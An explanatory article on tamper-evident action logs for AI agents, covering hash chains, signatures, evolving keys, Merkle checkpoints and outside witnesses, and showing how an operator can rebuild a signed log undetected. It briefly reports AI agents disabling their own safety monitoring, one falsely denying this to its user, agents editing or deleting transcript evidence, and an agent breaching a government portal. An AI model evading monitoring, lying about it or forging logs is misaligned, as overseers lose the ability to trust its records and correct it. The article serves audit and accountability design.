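# Why tamper-evident AI action logs depend on the operator's honesty, and what outside witnesses add

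## Who writes an AI action log, and who might want to change it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can search a database, edit files, send email or move money. An action log is an entry-by-entry record of what the agent did. Companies keep these logs mainly to debug their agents, but the logs also become evidence when an agent deletes a database or leaks a file, or when two firms disagree about who authorised what. A verifier is anyone who checks the log without having been present when the agent acted, such as a customer, an auditor, a regulator or a court.

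The operator is the party that runs the AI system and controls the machines and keys that produce its log. It writes, stores and signs the log, and it is usually also the party with the most to lose from it. Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, which means that a verifier can detect a later change, although nothing prevents the change. This works well against an intruder but much less well against the operator, so some designs add witnesses, which are outside parties that remember what a log looked like earlier and refuse to sign a version that contradicts it.

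### One run, eight actions

The harness is the software that drives the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) calls it the agent runtime and describes its loop. The harness sends the model a list of messages, and the model returns structured text, which may contain a request to call a tool with particular arguments. The harness parses the request, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the list back, until the task is finished or a step limit is reached. If the model requests an email, for example, the harness sends it, and the model has no direct contact with the mail server. Since the harness carries out the actions, it is the obvious place to write a log. The operator runs the harness and is therefore the log's author.

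Take an invented run. A retailer's support agent handles a refund request in eight actions:

1. It reads the customer's support ticket.
2. It looks up the customer's account.
3. It opens the customer's file, with address, orders and payment history.
4. It looks up the refund rules.
5. It emails the customer's file to an address outside the company.
6. It asks a supervisor to approve the refund, and the supervisor agrees.
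7. It issues the refund.
8. It replies to the customer.

Action 5 is a data leak, whatever caused it. The retailer is the operator. The verifiers are the customer, who hears about the leak some weeks later, and any privacy regulator who takes up the complaint.

Systems vary a lot in how much they record in each entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes one of the fuller formats. In that format, the entry for action 5 would include the call that the model proposed, with the email tool, recipient and attachment. It would identify the guardrail (an automatic rule that allows, blocks or escalates an action) that evaluated the call, give its verdict, and show that no human approved the email. It would also include the exact command that ran and its effect, such as the mail server's reply, along with the documents the agent had drawn on, the versions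 of the code it was running, and any other agent that had delegated the task to it.

The log omits the model's written reasoning because that reasoning varies between providers and raises privacy and intellectual property problems. The log also omits sensitive content, such as the customer's file, which the design keeps in separate, encrypted storage. It holds only a fingerprint of that content.

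### Hashes, chains and signatures

That fingerprint is a hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length; the widely used SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and even the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated output. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a person who saw a document last month and saved only its 32-byte hash can check whether a document they are shown today is the same one.

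Two programs can record the same event with its fields in a different order, which produces different hashes even though the content is the same. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, treats this as a security problem because a verifier could no longer tell whether a mismatch came from formatting or tampering. Well-designed log formats therefore allow only one exact way to write each entry.

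A hash chain is a log in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Entry 6 of the refund run, for example, contains the hash of entry 5. If somebody changes the recipient's address in entry 5, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 6. Updating that value changes the hash of entry 6, which then no longer matches the value stored in entry 7, and so on to the end of the log.

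Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what this catches by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its very end, without repairing the entries that followed. The chain exposed every reordering and nine in ten of the edits and deletions. It missed edits and deletions of the last entry because no entry followed it. It exposed none of the forks, in which somebody continues the same log in two different ways, because each branch is consistent with itself.

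Anyone who can write to the whole file can change an entry and then recompute every later hash, because hash functions are public and need no password. A digital signature solves part of this problem. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature over exact bytes. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one bit has changed. If the harness signs every entry, someone without the private key can still recompute the hashes but cannot produce a valid log.

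A signature shows that the holder of the key signed these bytes, but not when they signed them or whether they also signed a different version. The retailer could sign one version of entry 5 on Monday and another on Friday, and both signatures would pass verification.

### Integrity and completeness

Everything so far concerns integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since the harness recorded them. A log can have integrity without being complete, that is, without recording everything that happened. If the harness never writes an entry for action 5, the log's seven entries will still be properly chained, signed and unchanged, but the customer can't use them to answer the one question they have.

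Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. Brömme describes a worse case, in which a compromised logging pipeline suppresses the real message and records a harmless substitute, which then passes every later check. Integrity checks can't show whether an entry was true when it arrived, and they can't reveal actions that never reach the log. The main remedy for those missing actions is a record kept by someone other than the operator.

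Integrity also needs a reference point. A verifier checks a record by recomputing its hash and comparing it with a hash taken earlier, so "unchanged" means unchanged since the earlier hash was taken. If the only earlier hash is on the operator's own disk, the operator supplied both the record and the hash used to check it.

### Three adversaries

Suppose the retailer's harness chains and signs all eight entries. Whether that protects the customer depends on who wants to change them. In rising order of power, the candidates are:

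- a *keyless editor*, meaning an agent or intruder that can write to the log file but does not have the signing key;
- a *host attacker*, who takes over the machine at a known moment, and with it the harness and whatever keys it then holds;
- the *operator*, who has had the machine, the keys and the log from the start.

The table gives what each can do without a verifier noticing, if no outsider holds a copy of anything.

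| | Keyless editor | Host attacker | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Nothing; the signature check fails | Entries after the takeover; earlier ones if the key that signed them is still there | Any entry |
| Delete | Only entries at the end of the log | The same, plus anything written after the takeover | Any entry |
| Reorder | Nothing; the links break | Entries after the takeover; earlier ones if the old key is still there | Any entries |
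| Invent | Nothing; it cannot sign | New entries from the takeover on; earlier ones if the old key is still there | Any entry, with any date |
| Withhold | Can destroy the file, but the loss shows | Can stop recording from the takeover on | Can leave out entries, or show different people different logs |

The keyless editor is a realistic threat. Agents often have tools for editing files, and Pirch and colleagues found that all four agent systems they examined enforced file access at the same privilege level as they processed input, although good practice would separate the two. Brömme cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which documented attempts by AI agents to forge, edit or delete transcript evidence in a 2026 incident. The standard tools work well against this adversary, except at the end of the log. If the editor deletes entries 5 to 8, entries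 1 to 4 still form a valid log, and only someone who holds a later entry, or knows that there were eight, can tell that the rest are missing. This all assumes that the editor can't reach the key. Some agents can modify their own code, and one that rewrites the harness becomes a host attacker.

Bindschaedler and colleagues design against the host attacker, who takes over the machine at a moment they call *t_c*. Following a 1999 paper by the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, they distinguish entries written before *t_c* from those written after it. No logging system can guarantee the later entries, since the attacker now controls the writer, but it may be able to protect the earlier ones. In Schneier and Kelsey's method, the machine derives a new key after each entry and erases the old one, while a separate trusted machine keeps the starting key for checking. Somebody who breaks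 in after entry 6 finds the key for entry 7 but cannot work back to the one for entry 5. They can still cut the log short, and detecting that requires a copy stored elsewhere before the break-in.

For the operator, *t_c* is effectively the day the retailer first switched the machine on, so the guarantee about earlier history covers no entries. The retailer generated the first key and may have kept it, in which case erasing old keys does not stop it from rewriting the log. With that key, it can change the outside address in entry 5 to an internal one, or drop the entry and close the gap. It can move the supervisor's approval from entry 6 to a place before the email, where a hurried reader will take it as permission for both, or add an approval that nobody gave. It can then recompute the hashes and sign everything again, and the new log will pass every internal check.

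Brömme notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own trust domain may be tamper-evident, but a verifier still has to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the same point about CloudTrail, the service that records activity in Amazon's cloud. CloudTrail protects its log files with a chain of digests, but the verifier has to trust Amazon, and that assumption fails when Amazon is a party to a dispute.

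An honest company's log can still be altered, because "the operator" includes any employee with enough access and a reason to change it. Even an operator that has never altered an entry can't prove that from the log alone, because an honest log and a competent forgery look the same to outsiders.

### Two disclosures by OpenAI

Two events in 2026 show how much outsiders rely on an operator's account of what happened. OpenAI reported both events itself, and neither involved an altered log.

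On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring in two recent incidents, and that one of the agents then falsely told its user it had not. The company said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The false denial is a good reason to want a log instead of an agent's word. But the public knows about the incidents and the denial because OpenAI investigated its own systems and chose to publish what it found.

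The other case took longer to surface. On 19 June an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next day and confirmed for themselves within the week that the portal had a vulnerability.

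Australian officials could test their own portal, but they had to rely on OpenAI for much of the rest, including its statement that a review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that it had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI then apologised on 28 September and admitted that it should have handled its response better (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026).

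The prime minister's department, PM&C, later examined the government's side of the affair. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the reviewers judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting. They also wrote that AI developers have "the greatest visibility" of their models' behaviour, which is why others depend on what developers report.

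Security researchers who studied archived copies of the portal's code doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, noted on 25 September that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Releasing them might have settled the dispute for people who trusted OpenAI's records, but others would have needed a way to check that the file was the one the harness wrote in June.

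## Testing whether the operator can rebuild the log

Suppose the customer has complained, and somebody at the retailer wants to remove action 5 from the log, the email that sent the customer's file to an outside address. That person has the log file and the signing key, so a short script is enough to rebuild the log without that entry.

The details depend a little on the log format. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tool calls an AI agent may make, uses a typical one. Each entry stores its number, the hash of the entry before it and its own hash, which covers the previous hash, the number and the content. If Hₖ is the hash of entry k, then

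Hₖ = SHA-256(Hₖ₋₁, k, content of entry k)

and H₀ is a fixed starting value. Assume that the retailer's harness also signs each Hₖ. The rewrite goes like this:

1. Delete entry 5.
2. Renumber entries 6, 7 and 8 as 5, 6 and 7.
3. Recompute their hashes in order, starting from H₄, which has not changed.
4. Sign the three new hashes with the retailer's key.
5. Run the verification program on the result.

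| Number | Original entry | Hash | Rewritten entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Looks up the refund rules | H₄ | Looks up the refund rules | H₄ |
| 5 | Emails the file outside | H₅ | Asks for approval | new H₅ |
| 6 | Asks for approval | H₆ | Issues the refund | new H₆ |
| 7 | Issues the refund | H₇ | Replies to the customer | new H₇ |
| 8 | Replies to the customer | H₈ | (none) | (none) |

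The checker in *aiAuthZ* recomputes the chain from the starting value and reports the first break it finds, which can be a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash or an entry that does not match its own hash. The rewritten log has none of these breaks, so it passes. Its entries are numbered from 1 to 7, and each contains the hash of the one before. The signatures are also valid because they were made with the retailer's real key.

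A careful forger also has to hide other signs that the email was removed. The timestamps may show an unusual gap where the email used to be. The harness also fed the mail server's reply back to the model, so if later entries include a hash of what the model had read, those hashes cover a conversation that mentions the email. The retailer can fix both problems because it also holds the conversation.

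The retailer can get the details right more easily by running its own harness again on the same ticket, with the clock set back, imitation tools in place of the real ones and the email tool switched off. The harness will then write a natural-looking log of seven actions, and the retailer will only have to make up the date.

### The cost of a rewrite

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how long their recorder takes to write an entry. With a hash chain, the median was 48 microseconds on an Apple computer running Python, including the time to put the entry into its standard form. At that speed, rebuilding the three entries after the deleted email would take about 150 microseconds, and rebuilding a log of ten million entries from the beginning would take eight minutes.

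Signing adds time. The same prototype signed a blockchain transaction once every hundred entries, taking about 26 milliseconds each time. At that speed, one machine would need three days to sign each of the retailer's ten million entries. But each signature depends only on the hash of its own entry, so once the hashes are ready, the retailer can divide the signing among many machines. A hundred would finish in about 45 minutes. Most signing software is also much faster than the prototype's.

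These figures are rough, and a different log format or computer would change them severalfold. But the cost would have to be thousands of times higher to deter a company with a serious leak to hide.

### Why a better checker would not help

There is a general argument that even a more sophisticated verification program could not detect the rewrite, and it does not depend on the details of hash chains.

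Two versions of the day in question can end with the same log. In the first, the agent never sends the email, and an honest harness records seven actions in a log, L′. In the second, the agent sends the email and the harness records eight actions, but the retailer later replaces the log with L′. A verification program that accepts every honestly made log must accept L′ in the first case. If the program has only the log file and the retailer's public key, it receives the same bytes in the second case, so it must accept L′ there too.

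Allowing the program to make mistakes does not change much, because it receives the same input whether L′ is honest or forged. If it wrongly rejects an honest L′ one time in a hundred, it also rejects a forged L′ one time in a hundred, and any change that raises one rate raises the other equally.

The argument assumes that the forgery is good. An honest harness would not write a log in which the refund comes before the ticket, so a verifier can reject such a log without rejecting any honest ones. Real forgers make mistakes, and an investigator who can search backups or question employees may well find them, but those methods would work about as well on a log without cryptography.

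The other assumption is that the verifier has nothing from before the rewrite. Suppose the customer wrote down H₈, the hash of the last entry, on the day of the refund. H₈ would have been different if the agent had never sent the email, so the verifier can now use it to tell the two cases apart, and L′ fails verification.

Not every earlier fact will do:

- H₄ is no help, because the rewrite leaves the first four entries alone.
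- The number of entries catches a simple deletion, but the retailer can fill the gap with an invented entry, such as a second look at the refund rules.
- The retailer's public key is the same in both cases, so it cannot separate them, even if the verifier obtained it years ago.

The verifier therefore needs a value that depends on the disputed entry, was computed before the rewrite, and is stored where the operator cannot change it.

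Designers of logs for AI agents say much the same about their own systems. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a harness that keeps a chained record of checks on an agent's work. Its proof that the chain reveals changes holds only "assuming the adversary cannot recompute the suffix", meaning the entries after the change. An operator can recompute those entries, but can't change a hash that someone has already copied to a place outside the operator's control.

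*Bounded Loops* also states that a third party with only the run's directory can verify the result "without trusting the process that produced it". That claim is too strong when the operator is the suspect, because the operator can rewrite the directory. The design catches missing final entries by comparing the log with a list of planned steps, but the proof assumes that the adversary cannot change that list, and an operator can. The accompanying verification tool gives more cautious results. It reports separately whether the chain is consistent and whether its last hash matches one recorded elsewhere, and it does not count a check as passed when the evidence for it is missing.

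In *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens AI agents' genetic designs for biological risks, the same administrator controls the log and its verifier. According to its documentation, the chain detects accidental damage and unprivileged tampering "but not a privileged rewrite". *aiAuthZ* has the same limit unless someone has stored the latest hash externally. For that reason, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, would test a claim of tamper-proof logs against keys and a checkpoint (a signed statement of the log's size and overall hash) that another party holds.

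### Signatures, secret keys and secure hardware

Most of the usual defences rely on keeping a secret from the forger. The operator has the secrets, or can use them whenever it likes, so these defences mostly stop other people from forging the log.

Signatures can restrain the operator when someone else makes them. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, proposes that when an AI agent halts and needs a human decision, a named person should sign that decision with a key that only they hold. Fernandez tried nine ways of altering, forging or reusing 200 of these signed records, and the checker rejected all 1,800 attempts. If the supervisor in the refund run signed approvals like this, the retailer could not invent an approval or change what it covered, but it could still delete one. The signatures also would not protect the entry that matters to the customer,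 the one for action 5, because nobody outside the retailer's control signed it.

A *keyed hash*, also called a message authentication code, mixes a secret key into the hash so that only someone with the key can compute it. *BioFirewall* offers this as an option, and it stops an intruder who can write to the log but lacks the key. For an outside verifier, it is worse than a signature, because checking it requires the same secret key used to write it, while anyone can check a signature with a public key. The customer must either trust the retailer's word that the log passed or obtain the key. If the customer obtains it, both sides can forge entries, and a court cannot tell from the log which side forged an entry.

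The retailer can rebuild the log even if its signing key is kept in secure hardware that nobody can copy it from. It can send the three new hashes to the device for signing, just as it did with the originals. Brömme lists hardware-backed keys among the useful controls, and they do prevent a thief from taking the key.

A more elaborate device could store the last hash it signed and sign only entries that continue from there. This would obstruct the rewrite, because the retailer could not change the stored hash. The verifier would then have to trust the manufacturer and know which device the retailer was using in June, since the retailer could otherwise buy a second one and use it to sign a rewritten log from the beginning.

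The same goes for storage that nobody can overwrite. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes existing systems that send each entry to an external write-once device as the event happens. An intruder on the network cannot alter the entries already stored there, but the device's owner can replace it with a new one containing a rebuilt log.

### Keys that change after every entry

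The most sophisticated standard defence constantly replaces the key. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named its goal *forward integrity*, meaning that someone who steals today's key should not be able to forge yesterday's entries. In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001), they treated audit logs as one use of a more general idea.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, offer a cheap version for a machine that an attacker might one day capture. The full procedure is in an earlier conference paper by Schneier and Kelsey, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine starts with a random secret key, A₀, and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. It writes an opening entry, numbered 0, and then treats each entry k in the same way:

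1. It adds the entry to an ordinary hash chain.
2. It computes a keyed hash of the latest chain value, using the key Aₖ, and stores the result beside the entry as a tag.
3. It hashes Aₖ to produce the next key, Aₖ₊₁.
4. It erases Aₖ.

To check the log, the trusted machine starts from A₀, works out every later key in turn and recomputes the tags.

An intruder who takes over just after entry 6 finds only A₇ and cannot work back to A₅. They can hash A₇ to get A₈, A₉ and so on, and can therefore write whatever they like from entry 7 onwards with valid tags. (If the intruder arrives in the instant before the machine erases A₆, entry 6 is exposed too.)

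The intruder can delete old entries but can't replace them, since a new entry 5 would also need A₅. When the machine finishes a log properly, it writes a closing entry and erases the last key. An intruder can't forge an earlier closing entry, so a shortened log has no valid one. A log that was still open is harder to judge, because a machine that crashed after entry 4 would leave the same file as an intruder who deleted every later entry.

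A₀ has to be kept on a separate, trusted machine because, although a checker needs it to recompute the tags, an intruder who found it could forge the whole log. The trusted machine also acknowledges the log when it begins. It then has a record that the log exists, so an intruder can't erase the entire file and pretend the log never started.

Later systems keep the same basic assumptions. Nitro, which Zhao and colleagues built to record the requests that programs make to an operating system, shares a secret with an auditor at the start and periodically sends its logs to a trusted machine. It maintains a running tag that covers all the entries so far and saves copies of it from time to time. Nitro encrypts these copies because an intruder who could read them could cut the log back to an earlier point and replace the current tag with the matching old one.

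Breaking into a machine leaves entries in the log that the intruder wants to remove. Nitro tags each entry immediately and overwrites the key, so the key for those entries is gone by the time the intruder has full control. This does not protect against the retailer, which had full control before entry 0.

Evolving keys do not stop an operator from rewriting its log, even when an honest outsider holds A₀. The retailer's machine needs A₀ to compute A₁, regardless of who chose it, so the retailer can save a copy before its software carries out step 4. When the retailer later uses that copy to tag the seven-entry log, the outsider recomputes the tags and finds them all correct, because the outsider has the key but no record of the original entries.

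Oddly, Schneier and Kelsey list a computer whose controller wants to "rewrite history" among the intended uses. The examples around it help explain why. In one, a bank issues a customer an electronic wallet with physical protection that should keep the customer from reading its secrets for some time. The customer doesn't control the wallet's first key, whereas a company running an AI agent on its own servers usually controls the first key of its log.

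Schneier and Kelsey also note that a logging machine with a fast and reliable connection could avoid the problem by sending every entry to the trusted machine as it was written. Where that is impractical, they suggest that machines regularly exchange their latest chain hashes and record them in one another's logs. If a machine later rewrote its own history, its log would no longer match the hashes in the other logs. Unlike the evolving keys, exchanging hashes works against an operator, as long as the operator doesn't control all the machines.

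### What the published detection rates measure

Papers on tamper-evident logs often report attack detection rates of 90% or 100%. Those figures apply only to the attacker used in the test, who is usually much weaker than an operator.

The log in Fernandez's study links its entries with a keyed hash. The tests applied five kinds of tampering to ten-entry logs, 100 times each, and the checker caught all 500 cases. The attacks changed a field in a middle entry, removed a middle entry, swapped the first two entries, replaced a tag with random characters, or forged the first entry's tag and copied the forged value into the second entry so that the two appeared to match. The last attack fails because the first entry's tag must be a correct keyed hash of its contents, which the attacker can't compute without the key.

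All 500 trials therefore tested only an editor without the key. They also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they consist of five attacks repeated 100 times each. The checker does the same calculation every time, so repeating an attack adds little evidence beyond the first trial.

Fernandez did not test deleting the last entry, which a chain alone cannot reveal. *BioFirewall* allows for that case by letting the verifier supply an expected length and final hash from elsewhere. Fernandez also did not test an attacker who has the key. The program that adds entries needs the key, so an intruder who takes over that program probably gets it, and the operator already has it.

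The 90% that Bindschaedler and colleagues report for edits and deletions also needs careful reading, because it depends on where they chose to tamper and so is not the chance of catching a real attacker. Of the ten positions they tested, the chain missed tampering only at the last entry. The same chain would have scored 99.99% if they had attacked each of the 10,000 entries once, and zero if they had attacked only the last one.

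Grouping the entries into batches of a hundred raised the score to 100%. For each batch, the recorder combined the hashes of all the entries into a single hash called a *root*, which also exposed changes to the last entry. But the attacker in these tests did not recompute any hashes after changing an entry. An operator altering its own log would recompute them all, including the roots, and the new roots would match the altered entries. The change would go undetected as long as the original roots had never left the operator's machine.

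One of their tests comes close to the operator's rewrite, though they call it a fork. They recorded one version of the log, then used a second recorder to write another version that split off partway through. The second version was complete and consistent, with every hash correct. The retailer's seven-entry log is the same kind of fork, since it matches the original up to entry 4 and then diverges.

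Like the plain chain, the batches exposed none of the forks. The researchers then published the original log's roots on a blockchain, at a projected cost of a few dollars per 100,000 entries, and compared the second version of the log with them. This caught the fork at all ten positions. The attacker had the same capabilities as before, but the checker now had a record of the original that the attacker could not replace.

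## Placing checkpoints where the operator cannot change them

The simplest way to protect the customer is to have someone outside the retailer keep a copy of the log from the day of the refund. If the retailer later produces a different log, that person can compare the two. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) calls this a "digital safety-deposit box" and lists four problems with it. The holder can read everything in the box. Long documents are expensive to send and store. The holder may damage or lose its copy. The worst problem is that the holder may help the owner replace the contents.

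Sending a hash instead of the document solves the problems of privacy and expense. If the holder signs the hash and returns it, the sender can also check that the hash arrived undamaged. Whether the holder would help someone swap the hash for a different one depends on who the holder is.

To protect a log, the operator sends a checkpoint, which can be a few lines of text containing the log's name, the number of entries, a hash of the log's entire contents at that moment, and the operator's signature.

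The last hash in the refund log's chain, H₈, could serve as the hash of the whole contents. But to show that entry 5 belongs to a chain ending in H₈, the retailer has to reveal entries 6, 7 and 8 as well, because the verifier needs their content to recompute the later hashes. In a log of a million entries, the retailer might have to reveal nearly all of them, including those about other customers.

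### A tree over the eight actions

A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs instead of in a line. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for such a tree. They wrote them for public logs of web certificates, the files that browsers use to check a site's identity, but the rules suit any kind of entry. With SHA-256 as the hash function, they are:

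leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)

parent hash = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The symbol ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The single bytes 0x00 and 0x01 mark what kind of input follows. Without those bytes, an operator could join two sibling hashes from inside the tree and falsely present the result as a log entry, because that string would have the same hash as their parent node.

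For the refund run, the tree looks like this, with [5–6] standing for the hash that covers entries 5 and 6:

```
                      [1–8]  root
                 /             \
            [1–4]               [5–8]
           /     \             /     \
       [1–2]     [3–4]     [5–6]     [7–8]
       /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
      1     2   3     4   5     6   7     8
```

The root hash at the top depends on every entry and their order. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the rules split the list at the largest power of two below that number, so a seven-entry log has four entries on the left and three on the right.

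Both sides have to use the same rule for uneven lists. Bindschaedler and colleagues fill the gaps by repeating the last entry, so a batch of seven entries has the same root as a batch of eight whose last two entries are identical. Their entries carry sequence numbers, which would expose the repeat, but this ambiguity is a good reason to state the batch size in the checkpoint too.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

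Suppose a privacy regulator holds a checkpoint with size 8 and root [1–8], and the retailer hands over entry 5. The regulator can compute the leaf hash of entry 5 but lacks some of the other hashes on the way to the root. An *inclusion proof* is the list of those missing hashes. For entry 5 there are three: the leaf hash of entry 6, [7–8] and [1–4]. The regulator then does the following:

1. Hash entry 5 to get its leaf hash.
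2. Combine that with the leaf hash of entry 6 to get [5–6].
3. Combine [5–6] with [7–8] to get [5–8].
4. Combine [1–4] with [5–8] to get the root, and compare it with the checkpoint.

If the roots match, this exact entry was fifth in the log when the retailer made the checkpoint. To pass the check with an altered entry 5, the retailer would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

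Doubling the number of entries in the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. That is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a million entries and 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, for a billion. *Right to History* (2026), which uses a tree of this kind to record the actions of AI agents, cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events.

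The regulator sees only the content of entry 5, but could also guess the content of entry 6. The proof includes the leaf hash of entry 6, which is a short record of an approval, so somebody who knows the format could hash plausible versions until one matches. Adding a random string to each entry before hashing it makes this guessing infeasible.

Bindschaedler and colleagues go further and encrypt each entry's content with its own key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives only the keys to those three. But the recorder derives these keys from a single batch key, so an auditor who obtained that key, perhaps through a subpoena, could read every entry in the batch.

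Inclusion proofs can show that an entry is in the log, but the retailer chooses which entries to prove. It could give the customer entries 1 to 4 and 6 to 8, each with a valid proof. If the customer noticed that they did not receive entry 5, the retailer could reply that it is about somebody else. To check that claim, an auditor has to receive all eight entries and recompute the root.

### Proving that a longer log extends a shorter one

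Suppose that after the refund the agent handles another ticket in four actions, and the retailer issues a new checkpoint with size 12 and root [1–12]. A *consistency proof* lets the regulator check whether the first eight entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order, without seeing any entries.

Twelve entries split into eight and four, so

[1–12] = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ [1–8] ‖ [9–12])

The regulator already has [1–8] from the earlier checkpoint. The retailer supplies one hash, [9–12], as the whole proof. The regulator combines the two and compares the result with the new root.

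It is this short because eight is a power of two, which makes the old tree a complete branch of the new one. If the regulator's earlier checkpoint had covered six entries, the retailer would have to supply four hashes: [1–4], [5–6], [7–8] and [9–12]. The regulator would combine [1–4] and [5–6] to recompute the old root, then combine all four to compute the new one. Since both calculations use [1–4] and [5–6], the first six entries must be the same in both logs.

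A consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, plus one. For a million entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. Under the definition in *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020), it should be infeasible to produce a valid proof between two checkpoints unless the later log begins with the whole of the earlier one.

The operator also has little to compute, because the hash of a complete branch never changes as the log grows. Even recomputing everything is quick. *CATP* (2026), which describes a system that authorises and records coding agents' tool calls, reports that rechecking a log of 50,000 entries and preparing a checkpoint for an outsider took about 1.1 seconds. The data for the outsider came to 192 bytes.

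### Catching the rewritten log

Suppose that the regulator received the eight-entry checkpoint on the day of the refund, before the retailer rewrote its log without the email. The retailer has three ways to present the new log, and all of them fail:

- It can show the seven entries as they are, but the checkpoint gives a size of eight.
- It can put an invented entry in the email's place, but that changes the fifth leaf hash and with it [5–6], [5–8] and the root, which no longer matches the checkpoint.
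- It can wait until the log has grown and show only its newest checkpoint. The regulator will ask for a consistency proof from the old root, and the retailer can't produce one.

The retailer could accuse the regulator of inventing the old checkpoint, but the checkpoint bears the retailer's signature. If the retailer signs another eight-entry checkpoint with a different root, anybody can see that it has signed two incompatible histories. It could still claim that a thief used its key, and the checkpoints alone can't refute that.

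*Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a chained log for robots, notes that an attacker who replaces the log and all its external checkpoints can build a new history that passes verification. The retailer would find it difficult to replace every checkpoint. One surviving copy with a valid signature exposes the rewrite, so it makes sense to send each checkpoint, which is a few hundred bytes, to several holders.

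A checkpoint can show the regulator that the log has changed, but it cannot recover the deleted entry. If the retailer has destroyed every copy of entry 5, only a hash remains. Haber and Stornetta treated a missing document as fatal to its timestamp, which is fair when the owner is trying to prove something. Here the retailer benefits from the loss, so a contract or regulation should hold it against the operator when the operator fails to produce entries that match its checkpoint.

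### The rewrite window

A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the operator made it. Entries written since the last outside checkpoint form the *rewrite window*, and the operator can change them as freely as if there were no checkpoints.

*CATP* reports a test of this on a 600-entry log, with an outside auditor holding checkpoints taken at entries 200 and 400. The testers cut the log to 550 entries in one trial and to 350 in another, and the system's own check accepted both. The auditor caught the cut to 350, because 350 entries can't reproduce the checkpoint root that covers 400. It could not detect the cut to 550, because no checkpoint covered the last 200 entries, so they could be deleted without the auditor noticing.

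How much this matters depends on how quickly the operator reacts. Suppose the retailer sends a checkpoint every T hours and needs d hours to discover a leak and decide to hide it. If leaks are equally likely at any time, the retailer can still hide a fraction 1 − d/T of them, or none if d is longer than T. The table assumes the agent writes 20,000 entries a day at a steady rate.

| Time between checkpoints | Most entries open to change | Leaks the retailer can erase if it reacts in 6 hours | If it reacts in 10 minutes |
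|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20,000 | 75% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 833 | None | 83% |
| 7.2 minutes | 100 | None | None |

In the refund case, the customer complains after some weeks. If the retailer first learns of the leak from that complaint, even daily checkpoints would have been enough. If an internal alarm alerts the retailer within minutes, checkpoints need to be much more frequent. No interval helps if the retailer has programmed its harness in advance to leave such emails out of the log, because the entry is missing from the first checkpoint.

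Agents also work in bursts, so checkpoints sent every 100 entries might be a few minutes apart during the day and three hours apart at night. The retailer could limit both the number of entries and the time between checkpoints by sending one after 100 entries or ten minutes, whichever comes first.

The operator can also widen the window on purpose. Suppose the retailer sends its checkpoints at midnight and discovers the leak at three in the afternoon. It has nine hours to rewrite the day's entries, and if it needs longer, it can send the checkpoint two days late and blame a network failure. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this strategic delay among the limits of their system. They write that outside monitoring of how regularly the checkpoints arrive would help, but somebody has to do the monitoring. In their design, the agent also keeps working during a real outage, and the window grows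 until the connection returns.

A publishing schedule needs a deadline that outsiders know, a holder that records when each checkpoint arrives, and some consequence for lateness. At a minimum, a verifier should treat all the entries in a late checkpoint as unprotected until the checkpoint arrived. An operator that wants to be believed could also have its harness pause the agent whenever a checkpoint is overdue, though an outage at the holder would then stop the agent too.

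Brömme suggests timing checkpoints by risk. Routine messages can wait for the next batch, while the harness sends a checkpoint immediately for external tool calls, data transfers, human approvals and privilege changes. In the refund run, the harness would send checkpoints immediately after the email, the approval and the refund. The one after the email would protect entries 1 to 4 as well, since every checkpoint covers the whole log so far. The weakness is that the operator's own software decides which actions are risky.

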